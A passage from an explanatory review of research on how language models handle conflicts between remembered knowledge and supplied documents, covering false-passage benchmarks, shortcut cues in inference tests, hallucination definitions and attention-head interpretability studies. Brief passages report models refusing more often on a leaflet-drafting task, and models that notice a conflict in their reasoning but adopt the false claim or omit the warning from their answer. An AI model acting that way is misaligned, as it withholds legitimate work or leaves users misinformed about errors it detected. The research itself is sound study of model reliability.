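By 2024, following a false passage was the far more common failure in this test. But the two columns are not directly comparable, because the second includes many questions on which a model had learned little in training. GPT-4o, for instance, answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without a passage, and its wrong answers there were probably guesses.

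The models followed false passages less often when they had more prior confidence in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. A 0.1 increase in that probability went with a drop of between about 1 and 4.5 percentage points in how often the model followed the passage.

Models also followed a passage less often when its answer was further from their own. For example, one question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference passage gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. When the dose in the passage was changed to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 300 mg, the model returned to its original 20 mg. Rejecting 300 mg avoided a dangerous error, but the model's answer was still wrong. A smaller change to a dose is harder to detect and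 could still harm a patient.

A fact's popularity may be a poor guide to whether a passage will change a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that passages were less likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or are disputed, and that this was a better predictor of a changed answer than popularity. This is a problem for cases such as the Varenian finance minister, where a current document is most useful.

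Reducing one failure tends to increase the other. Wu and colleagues had models answer each question with and without the passage, then kept the answer whose probability was higher relative to other answers produced the same way. This cut GPT-4o's context bias by about two thirds but quadrupled its prior bias. Overall accuracy still improved because context bias had been much more common.

### Health questions with real documents

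ClashEval's false passages are edited versions of true ones. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used documents that people had actually put on the web. Their 920 test cases each pair a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, with one document that agrees with the scientific evidence and one that contradicts it. They define two failure rates, much like those of Wu and colleagues:

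over-reliance on memory = (wrong both without a document and with the correct one) / (wrong without a document)

vulnerability to misleading context = (right without a document but wrong with the incorrect one) / (right without a document)

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had failure rates of 66.5% and 58.7%. Meditron3, a version of the same model with further training on medical text, had lower rates of both kinds of failure, at 38.3% and 31.9%, so a decrease in one does not always come with an increase in the other. But the medical version of another model, Qwen2.5, became better at using correct documents and worse at resisting incorrect ones.

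Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail by relying on memory than by following misleading text. Their conclusion holds for the rates but not for the number of errors. Meditron3 was wrong without a document in only 17.6% of cases, so over-reliance on memory affected about 7% of all cases, while incorrect documents misled it in about a quarter. Which failure does more harm in practice depends on how often the model's memory is wrong and how often the documents are wrong.

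Neither rate includes a third kind of failure, in which the model answers correctly without a document but wrongly after receiving a correct one. Llama 3.1 did this in 15.3% of all cases, and Meditron3 in only about 2%. With the correct document, Llama 3.1 answered 30.0% of cases wrongly; about half of those errors were this kind of failure, and the rest were over-reliance. The documents average more than 2,300 words, so Llama 3.1 may have misread them or lost track of the relevant part.

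The larger commercial models used correct documents much better. GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.5% without a document, 97.5% with the correct one, and 64.5% with the incorrect one. When it received both, it scored 94.5% if the correct document came first and 81.1% if the correct document came second.

The instructions make the second failure rate hard to interpret. Whenever Zhang and colleagues supplied a document, they told the model to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that repeats a false claim from the document has followed its instructions, but the test counts its answer as wrong. A conflict policy is meant to solve this problem. The test usefully measures how often a false document leads to a false answer, but it cannot show that the model should have overruled the document.

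The questions are yes-or-no, and the correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would score nearly as well as Llama 3.1 did without a document. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" when they lack the relevant knowledge, and that this tendency shrinks when the same question offers two written-out options instead of yes or no. This bias could explain some of the apparent resistance to false documents.

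### Recent models

Since 2023, models have improved most clearly at following instructions about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by a question about who directed the film. In some runs, the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn, and the false sentence was attributed to a "new source". In others, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

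| Model | Right without the sentence | Followed the sentence alone | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | 53% | 71% |

The last column comes from a smaller set of 100 questions. When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. McKenna and colleagues had found that such instructions made little difference, but on a different task.

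The high rates in the third column do not necessarily show poor judgement. The prompt gave no reason to doubt the false sentence, and a user who states a fact and then asks about it may want it repeated. The models also did not know many of the answers, but that cannot fully explain the rates. In another version, the prompt reminded the models of their earlier answer before giving the false sentence. Even on questions they had answered correctly, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98% of the time and Claude 93%.

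After a model had given an answer, it was more likely to switch to the false one if the subject was less popular. Claude switched for 95% of the least popular subjects and 72% of the most popular, and GPT-5.5's figures were almost the same.

Models follow instructions less well on harder tests. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), whose 2026 revision includes GPT-5.2, used whole passages and multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 could not fully ignore either its own knowledge or the passage when told to. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage contained an absurd claim, such as that a dance party had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, than if the passage matched its own knowledge. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that matched that knowledge, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible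 one that contradicted it.

The drop to 33.7% probably overstates the problem. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, and the test counted only the one GPT-5.2 gave first. Switching to the other answer broke the instruction but did not always mean accepting a falsehood. Still, the contrast with the 6% for GPT-5.5 suggests that an instruction that works against one bare sentence may fail against a well-argued passage.

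Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided both problems by using only questions with one correct answer that every model in the study gave at least 80% of the time. The 86 questions covered health, psychology and economics at an advanced level. For each one, a language model wrote a document supporting the most believable wrong answer. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

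On multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the document's false answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own knowledge most often. All the models did better on an older benchmark with more obviously false passages, so a good score on such a benchmark is little evidence of how a model handles believable errors.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether responses told the user about the conflict, which a memorisation ratio does not measure. Only about a third did, and those were much more likely to give the right answer. However, Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict but still adopted the false claim. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answer could miss the warning.

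In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, Claude refused more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error. Across all five models, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible. The models rated plausibility themselves, so human experts might rank the documents differently. As with the olanzapine doses, though, the models passed on many of the errors that a reader would probably miss.

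## Surface cues in the input that stand in for reasoning

The relative frequency bias that McKenna and colleagues found depends on the wording of the sentences, not on any remembered fact. Other surface cues can also determine a model's answer, such as the word "not", a familiar sentence pattern or, in a picture, an object's usual surroundings. Researchers can study these cues without access to the training data by adding a cue to a prompt or removing it and checking whether the answer changes.

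### Inference tests that models could pass without reading

The older evidence comes from the same inference task that McKenna and colleagues used. Its usual labels are "entailment" (the premise implies the conclusion), "contradiction" (the premise rules out the conclusion) and "neutral" (neither).

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that received only the hypothesis, without the premise. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, the classifier was right 69% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would be right 34% of the time. The best systems of the time, which also received the premise, reached 89%.

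The way people wrote the sentences explains much of this. Workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one conclusion for each label, and an easy way to contradict a caption is to deny it. From a caption about a boy in a large pool, one worker produced "Nobody is in a pool". Poliak and colleagues measure how far a word gives away the label l by

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

where count(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the conclusions and count(w, l) is the number of times it occurs in those with that label. For the phrase "nobody is", *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives a value of exactly 1 for "contradiction".

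Word overlap is another such cue. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, for training pairs with this kind of overlap. The first sentence implied the second in 2,158 pairs and did not in 261, so a model that always answers "entailment" for such pairs is right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation only in the first sentence, so a model can classify those correctly by using negation as a second shortcut.

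McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, in which overlap gives the wrong answer half the time. BERT and three older models were almost always right when overlap gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem, so the networks could learn the distinction but had seen too few cases that required it.

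### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, put similar questions to eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Their test, Shortcut Suite, compares 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs with six other sets. The first three come from HANS:

- lexical overlap, as in the example of the doctor and the actor;
- subsequence, where the conclusion is an unbroken run of words from the premise ("The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not imply that the senators contacted them);
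- constituent, where the conclusion is a complete clause of the premise ("Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not imply that the student waited);
- negation, which adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the conclusion of an ordinary pair;
- position, which repeats a phrase such as "red is red" five times before or after one of the sentences;
- style, which turns the premise into the English of the Bible.

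The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models when the researchers added the negation phrase. For the last two columns, the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Question only | With solved examples | With reasoning | With examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 34.2 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 23.1 | 32.3 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
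| GPT-3.5 | 16.9 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.3 | 23.0 | 23.3 | 17.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.3 | 12.6 | 3.7 | 12.4 |

GPT-4's score fell the most in the first column, from 85.6% to 54.3%, partly because it started highest. Llama 2 70B started at only 57.7%, closer to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

Some of the loss may come from the added phrases. Yuan and colleagues treat all six as necessarily true, but a careful reader could dispute phrases such as "history never change" and "nothing comes from nothing", and might switch to "neutral". GPT-4 instead gave more "contradiction" answers, as we would expect if it associated "not" with that label.

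The position and style sets are weaker evidence of shortcuts. When given only the question, GPT-4 lost 18.2 points on the position set and 15.6 on the style set. But "red is red" does not point to any particular label, and the program that rewrote the premises may have changed their meaning. These losses show that irrelevant text and unfamiliar language make the task harder.

GPT-4 had nearly solved the lexical overlap set, answering 96.7% correctly when the premise implied the conclusion and 100% when it did not. The constituent set was harder. Yuan and colleagues report that reasoning raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the misleading half of this set from 0.8% to 41.7% but lowered it on the other half from 95.9% to 53.9%. Its average stayed at about 48%, slightly worse than guessing. The model no longer answered "entailment" nearly every time, but it was no better at telling the two halves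 apart. GPT-4 did improve with reasoning, from 80% to 94% on the misleading half, and stayed at about 96% on the other.

A preference for one label is easy to mistake for reliance on a shortcut. When given solved examples, ChatGLM3, a small model, answered "entailment" to every pair in the three HANS sets. But it was also right on only 35.6% of ordinary pairs, about the same as giving one answer every time, so there is little reason to think it was reacting to word overlap.

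Solved examples in a prompt can supply a cue. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call shortcuts "acquired" if a model picks them up from examples in the prompt and "instinctive" if it brings them from training. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading half of the constituent set dropped from 40.2% without examples to 9.3% with ordinary MNLI examples. With examples from the shortcut sets, it scored 35.0%. Yuan and colleagues write that examples from the shortcut sets were still worse than none, but in their results GPT-3.5 did better with them than with none on seven of nine measures.

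They also conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason first. On the misleading half of the constituent set, for example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was right 11.1% of the time and the 8-billion version 40.1%. Du and colleagues had found the opposite in the research on BERT and related models, where larger versions did better on unusual data. The effect of size probably depends on the model family and how people use the models, since GPT-4 did better than any Llama model on the same test.

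Yuan and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The models rarely reported confidence below 60%, and their confidence was often far above their accuracy. This gap was larger on the shortcut sets than on ordinary pairs, which the researchers describe as heightened confidence in the shortcuts. The gap would also grow if accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. In either case, the reported confidence would give a user little warning of errors.

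All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but later tests still have to guard against the same problem. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of questions about cause and effect, arranges its questions so that a model relying on similarity in meaning should get them wrong. Its designers found that models could still exploit patterns in the phrasing, so they added a second way of wording the questions and balanced the two. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning research, models doing arithmetic without written steps often ignore the order of the numbers even when it matters, as in subtraction.

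### Names that point away from the answer

In a question with several steps, a model may guess from the names it mentions instead of working through them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, built a test of this called EUREQA from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. (This is a different team from the one that hid words from BERT.) One of their simplest questions asks for the person who produced the film *Gardener of Eden* and starred in *J. Edgar*. Only Leonardo DiCaprio did both, but a model could also guess his name because it often appears near both titles. The researchers make the question longer as follows:

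1. They replace "J. Edgar" with "Film B".
2. They identify Film B by a fact (Brian Grazer produced it) and by its relation to something else (Company C made it).
3. They identify Company C in the same way, and continue for up to five layers. Only the last person or thing in the chain keeps its name.

A solver has to start from that last name and work backwards. The question also contains names from the facts about each layer, and these may suggest someone else. On a three-layer version, ChatGPT answered "Adam Sandler". Li and colleagues suspect that "Eden" suggested "Adam", which is also the name of the film's writer and of its main character. They did not plant Sandler as a wrong answer, so their explanation of the trigger is a guess, but subsequence tracing could test it.

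The table shows accuracy in per cent when the prompt included two worked examples.

| Layers | ChatGPT | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3 | 49.3 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 63.7 |
| 3 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 24.3 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 39.0 | 21.5 | 61.9 |

Without the examples, GPT-4 fell from 60.3% with one layer to 46.9% with five, and ChatGPT from 22.3% to 7.2%.

Nearly all of the loss in the table comes with the second layer. If GPT-4 had solved the layers one by one, with a 76% chance of success at each, it would have answered about 25% (0.76⁵) of the five-layer questions correctly, but it answered 62% correctly. A likely reason is that the second layer hides one of the two names closest to the answer (*J. Edgar*), while the other (*Gardener of Eden*) remains visible however long the chain becomes. A model that guesses from the visible names would lose accuracy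 when the first name is hidden and then level off.

Li and colleagues found more direct signs of guessing. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answer was to the other names in the question. GPT-4 did better when the similarity was higher, and the number of layers made little difference at a given similarity. This is only a correlation, and questions with closely related names may also involve better-known facts. *Opening the Black Box* describes research that looked inside the network. Researchers could find a representation of the intermediate person or thing when a model worked through a chain, but not when the question invited a shortcut.

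Missing facts do not seem to explain the failures. The researchers kept only questions whose individual facts ChatGPT had confirmed, but this is a weak check because a model that answers "yes" to everything would pass. In a better check, they gave GPT-4 lists of candidates from DBpedia that always included the right ones. Its accuracy on five-layer questions was 62.0%, practically the same as without the lists. Two doctoral students in computer science averaged 95% on a sample of these questions, but they could search the whole database, so the comparison with GPT-4 is not fair.

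### A sentence pattern tied to a subject

Grammar can also act as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a trained model that answers "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when asked the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The two questions have the same sequence of parts of speech, which the researchers call a syntactic template. However, the example is weak evidence that the model relies on grammar, because the word "Paris" alone might produce "France".

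For a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 sentences about 17 kinds of relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each relation had its own grammatical pattern, and the wording was deliberately vague so that only the pattern indicated the relation. They then changed the words but kept the pattern, or used the pattern of a different relation. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer, with the wordings for "country" as examples.

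| Wording between the two names | Usual pattern for the relation | Pattern from another relation |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms: "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms: "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense: "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
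| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The grammatical pattern evidently had an effect only when the words made some sense. When the wording was nonsense, the model rarely gave the familiar answer even though the pattern was unchanged, and the smaller models did little better, at 0.24 and 0.22. Shaib and colleagues conclude that grammar can override meaning, mainly because antonyms made no difference as long as the pattern was the usual one. But the antonyms in this example partly cancel out, since lacking a detachment is close to having an association, so the nonsense wording is a clearer test.

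The low scores in the last column are also less damaging than they seem. A smaller version of the model was once given "Catalonia" in the pattern for what kind of thing something is. It answered "province", which the researchers counted as wrong because they expected "Spain". But the pattern was the only indication in the training sentences of which relation was meant, so the model had learned what the data taught. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use grammar as a cue, but not that it would do so when the meaning of a question is clear.

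The researchers also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training data with fixed question templates. On a tweet sentiment task, with some template words replaced by synonyms, accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar templates to 0.48 on unfamiliar ones for OLMo-2 7B, from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, and from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the researchers defined "familiar". They could not see which templates went with which examples in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Any model that gives similar answers to similar questions will do better on the "familiar" templates, whether or not grammar plays a part. The number of test cases may also have been very small, as Llama 4's scores on familiar templates are all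 multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they cannot confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.

When GPT-4o-mini was asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, it answered "positive", as if the question had no "not" in it.

Two other experiments changed the training data and so give firmer evidence that models learn such links from it. Tülu 3, an open model, tends to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths questions. *Chunky Post-Training* traced the phrase to a set of fine-tuning examples, and when the researchers deleted it from them, the trained model never used it. Wang and colleagues made one question template increasingly typical of questions about a person's profession. As this link grew stronger, the model's answers about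 people it had learned about in training became less accurate.

### Usual surroundings in pictures

Models that read images can report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 list cues that often appear with an object, such as a feeder with a bird, and used a detection program to find pictures with and without them. They then asked five models whether the object was present in pictures that did not contain it. On the ImageNet photo collection, the models wrongly said yes in 12.7% of cases on average when the cue was present and 0.8% when it was not. On another collection, COCO, the averages were 14.3% and 2.0%. The researchers tried many cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect, so these figures describe the worst case. A newer model, Qwen3.5, released in 2026, still had rates of 18.8%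 and 1.9% on ImageNet. Naming the misleading cue in the prompt did not reliably help.

### Hallucination or wrong label

A model that describes a bird beside an empty feeder has hallucinated, because its description includes something that is not in the picture. BERT's errors on HANS were classification errors rather than hallucinations, because BERT only sorted sentence pairs into classes and produced no statements.

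With chat models, the same shortcut can produce a wrong label or a faithfulness hallucination. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the conclusion that the professor recommended the bankers. The model output "entailment", which was the wrong label out of three. Its written reasoning also included the claim that the conclusion simply restated the premise, which is a faithfulness hallucination because it misstates the supplied text.

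Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, even the label could count as a hallucination, because it amounts to a claim that one sentence implies the other. Applied strictly, however, this definition makes every wrong answer in a multiple-choice test a hallucination, and the word then means only "error". Lovenia and others, cited by Hosseini and colleagues, argue for keeping hallucination separate from general incorrectness. It seems more useful to ask whether the answer would give a reader a false belief about the world or the document. Wrongly answering "yes" when asked whether a rulebook grants a certain right would do so, but labelling a mildly cheerful tweet "neutral" would not, because people can reasonably disagree about the label.

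Most of the errors on EUREQA count as hallucinations by this test, since the model names the wrong person. Li and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4's wrong responses and found that 80% contained a made-up intermediate step that was plausible but false. In one case, GPT-4 identified the founder of a rocket company as Elon Musk, when the chain led to Jeff Bezos.

Other shortcut failures involve no false statement. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained on a mixture of factual and mathematical questions, with an irrelevant marker added to some of the factual ones. The agents later made many unnecessary web searches when the marker appeared in a maths problem. These searches waste time and money. A shortcut can also lead to a correct answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a response as shortcut reasoning if the model answers correctly with a hint in the prompt but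 incorrectly without it. The correct answer is not a hallucination, although the written reasoning may misrepresent how the model reached it.

We cannot tell from Shortcut Suite how many of the models' errors come with false statements. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to look for contradictions in the models' written reasoning, and it found them in more than half of the responses for most models. But it also flagged 89% of GPT-4's responses on the misleading half of the lexical overlap set, where all of GPT-4's answers were right. A correct explanation there has to repeat the false conclusion to reject it, and the checker probably misclassified this as a contradiction.

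## What happens inside the network when memory and context compete

The tests so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also read and change the values the network computes in between. This lets them look for where an answer remembered from training, or one stated in the context, enters the computation, and see what happens when they weaken either.

### The running sum

Inside the network, each token of the prompt has its own list of numbers, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds something to the list:

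x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l,

where x_l is a token's list after layer l, a_l comes from the layer's attention heads and m_l from its feed-forward block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's running sum. A layer has a dozen or more heads. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and earlier research had linked these blocks to storing facts.

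After the last layer, the network converts the last token's sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Researchers can apply the same conversion to a single head's contribution and find, say, that it adds two points to "Warsaw" and takes one from "London". They can also apply it to the sum partway through the network. This technique, called the logit lens, can mislead, especially in the early layers.

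### One prompt with a false statement in it

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. The model can copy "London" from the prompt, but it has to recall "Warsaw" from memory. They paired each country with every other country's capital, which gave about 63,000 prompts.

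Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used the same kind of prompt to trace the computation in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers, and in GPT-J. They set the contribution of some part of the network to zero over several neighbouring layers and measured how the answer's probability changed. For the Polish prompt, their results suggest this order:

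1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks enrich each word's own sum. The sum for "Poland" comes to hold facts about Poland, probably including its capital.
2. Attention heads carry the question to the last token, first "capital" and then "Poland".
3. In the middle and later layers, some heads read "London" where the prompt states it and add it to the last token's sum. Others read "Poland" and add "Warsaw".

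The evidence for the last step comes from blocking the last token's attention to particular words. When the model answered from memory, blocking "London" made "Warsaw" more probable. Blocking "Poland" in the false sentence made "Warsaw" less probable, so the false sentence also helps the model recall the true answer. Removing the late feed-forward blocks made little or no difference.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence and a false one together, and it chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. But it now copied "Warsaw" from the true sentence instead of drawing it from the word "Poland". This may be relevant to Xie and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 prefers passages that agree with its memory. Memory might determine only which passage the model copies from.

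How often a place name appears in the training text affects whether a model answers from memory or from context. Yu and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, answered from memory more often for countries that appear more often in that text. The models were also less likely to adopt a false capital from the context if it was a common name, such as Beijing, than if it was a rare one, such as Palikir. This seems to contradict the finding that wrong answers tend towards famous names. A likely explanation, as suggested earlier for Helsinki and its apples, is that a model that has learned a lot about Beijing has more evidence that it is not in Poland.

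### Changing the heads

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts. One of its prompts begins with "Redefine", states that the iPhone was developed by Google, and then repeats the sentence without its last word. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated that study and extended it to a newer model. The table shows how far each group of researchers could shift the answers.

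| Study | Model | Change to the network | Answers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | One head that favours memory, multiplied by −0.7 | Stated | 26% | 86% |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | The same head strengthened | Remembered | 43% | 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Two attention weights multiplied by 5 | Remembered | 4% | 50% |
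| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Three attention weights multiplied by 5 | Remembered | 30% | 50% |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Heads that work against memory removed | Remembered | 50% | 94% |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Heads that work against the context removed | Stated | 50% | 89% |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One head switched off, or two strengthened | Remembered | 15% | 22% |

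Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses its effect, so it lowers the score of "Warsaw" instead of raising it. The jump from 26% to 86% therefore shows how much this reversal can change the answers, not how much the head contributes in normal use. Remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%, which is 39 points against a gain of 60, so about a third of the gain apparently came from answers that had named neither city.

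The heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened attend to the false answer, "Google", and lower its score, while doing little for "Apple". Suppose "Google" has a score of 15 and "Apple" 14, after one of these heads has already taken half a point off "Google". Multiplying the head's effect by five takes off another two points, so "Google" falls to 13 and "Apple" wins with its score unchanged. In GPT-2 small, two of the 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false answer. Without them, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%.

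Suppressing the false answer does not guarantee that the model gives the true one. Dotsinski and colleagues reworded the prompts so that a question followed the false statement. Strengthening the same two heads then cut the number of prompts on which GPT-2 small gave the false answer from 2,171 to 175, but the number on which it gave the true answer rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the other 1,403 prompts, it gave neither answer.

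Rewording the prompt had a large effect even before anyone changed the network. Only 5% of GPT-2's answers came from memory with the repeated sentence, compared with 50% with a question. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but much of the "context use" in the original experiment was probably the model repeating the sentence's earlier ending.

### Disagreement about which heads matter

Jin and colleagues chose attention heads using only questions about capitals, then removed the same heads for other kinds of question. In Llama 2 7B, the share of remembered answers rose from 19% to 74% for official languages and from 31% to 91% for continents. The gain was smaller in GPT-2 XL, from 37% to 51% for countries. They conclude that the heads are universal.

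Yu and colleagues found the opposite. The output of their memory head consists largely of geographical words, and on CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, the same change reduced both remembered and stated answers. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the important heads vary with the subject. When they sorted the prompts of Ortu and colleagues by subject, strengthening the two heads made the true answer more likely than the competing one only for cars, computers and telecommunications.

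These findings can be reconciled, because the questions Jin and colleagues used to test their attention heads on other relations were also about geography. A head that handles places could work for capitals, languages and continents but be useless for films. In their one broader test, which used real search questions with retrieved passages, removing heads raised the share of correct answers the model recovered by 6.2 points on average. This is some evidence of generality, but much weaker than the results on capitals.

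More than half of Ortu and colleagues' prompts were about cars or computers, and in those the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". This may be why they found that in early layers the true answer is strongest at the product's name. On other topics, Dotsinski and colleagues found little sign of the true answer at the subject's name.

Researchers also disagree about whether they can strengthen memory at all. Yu and colleagues gained only a few points, even when they reversed a head that favours the answer stated in the prompt. Jin and colleagues gained 44 points on average, but they removed a tuned percentage of all heads. If many heads copy from the prompt, reversing one leaves the others still copying. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their own success came from a wider range of topics, different wording or a more precise change.

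In Llama 3.1, the method may have failed because the computation is spread over more attention heads, or because the logit lens did not find the right ones. The lens showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final scores appeared in the last layer. Dotsinski and colleagues leave both explanations open and expect the same difficulty with larger models.

Even where removing attention heads works, a plain instruction can work about as well. Telling Llama 2 7B to use the prompt raised the share of answers about capitals that came from the prompt from 54% to 97%, the same as removing heads did. But telling it to use its memory lowered the share that came from memory from 46% to 36%. Recent models follow such instructions much better, at least when the prompt contains a single false sentence.

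### From one word to whole answers

The interventions are good causal evidence that attention heads in the later layers can determine a one-word answer in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but weak evidence about long answers from large models. In a summary of several hundred tokens, most tokens have no single memorized alternative that competes with the context, and an error may depend on what the model wrote a paragraph earlier.

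Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied longer answers. (This is a different team from the one behind subsequence tracing.) They used RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and descriptions that models wrote from supplied documents, in which people had marked the hallucinations. For each token that Llama 2 7B generated, they computed two scores:

- The context score takes the tenth of the document's tokens to which a head attends most, averages their final sums, and measures how similar that average is to the sum for the token being generated.
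- The memory score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the predicted probabilities, by applying the logit lens just before and just after it.

The average context score was lower for hallucinated responses than for truthful ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Memory scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues attribute the errors partly to heads missing information in the document, but more often to the network losing information that a head had already picked up.

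They also tested the link by adding noise to the copying heads or amplifying the late feed-forward blocks. Both changes made truthful responses less probable, and more so than disturbing other heads and blocks did. This shows that truthful responses depend on those parts, but not that the same parts caused the original hallucinations. In a better test, they did the reverse, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the late blocks whenever a token's combined score was high. GPT-4o, acting as judge, tended to rate the resulting answers as more truthful.

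The role given to late feed-forward blocks conflicts with Jin and colleagues' finding that removing those blocks hardly affected answers about capitals. The studies used different models, tasks and measurements. The memory score counts any change in the probabilities, including one that fixes the grammar, so it can be high even when the model has not recalled a fact.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, raise a similar objection: ReDeEP links its scores to hallucination but never checks that they measure the use of memory or context. ReDeEP also depends on choosing particular heads and layers for each model and dataset. LUMINA instead replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and compares the next-token probabilities. With its standard settings, the context score for a token works out as

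E = ½ |v − v′|²,

where v is the average embedding of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities given the real documents, and v′ is the same average given the random ones. (All embeddings have length 1.)

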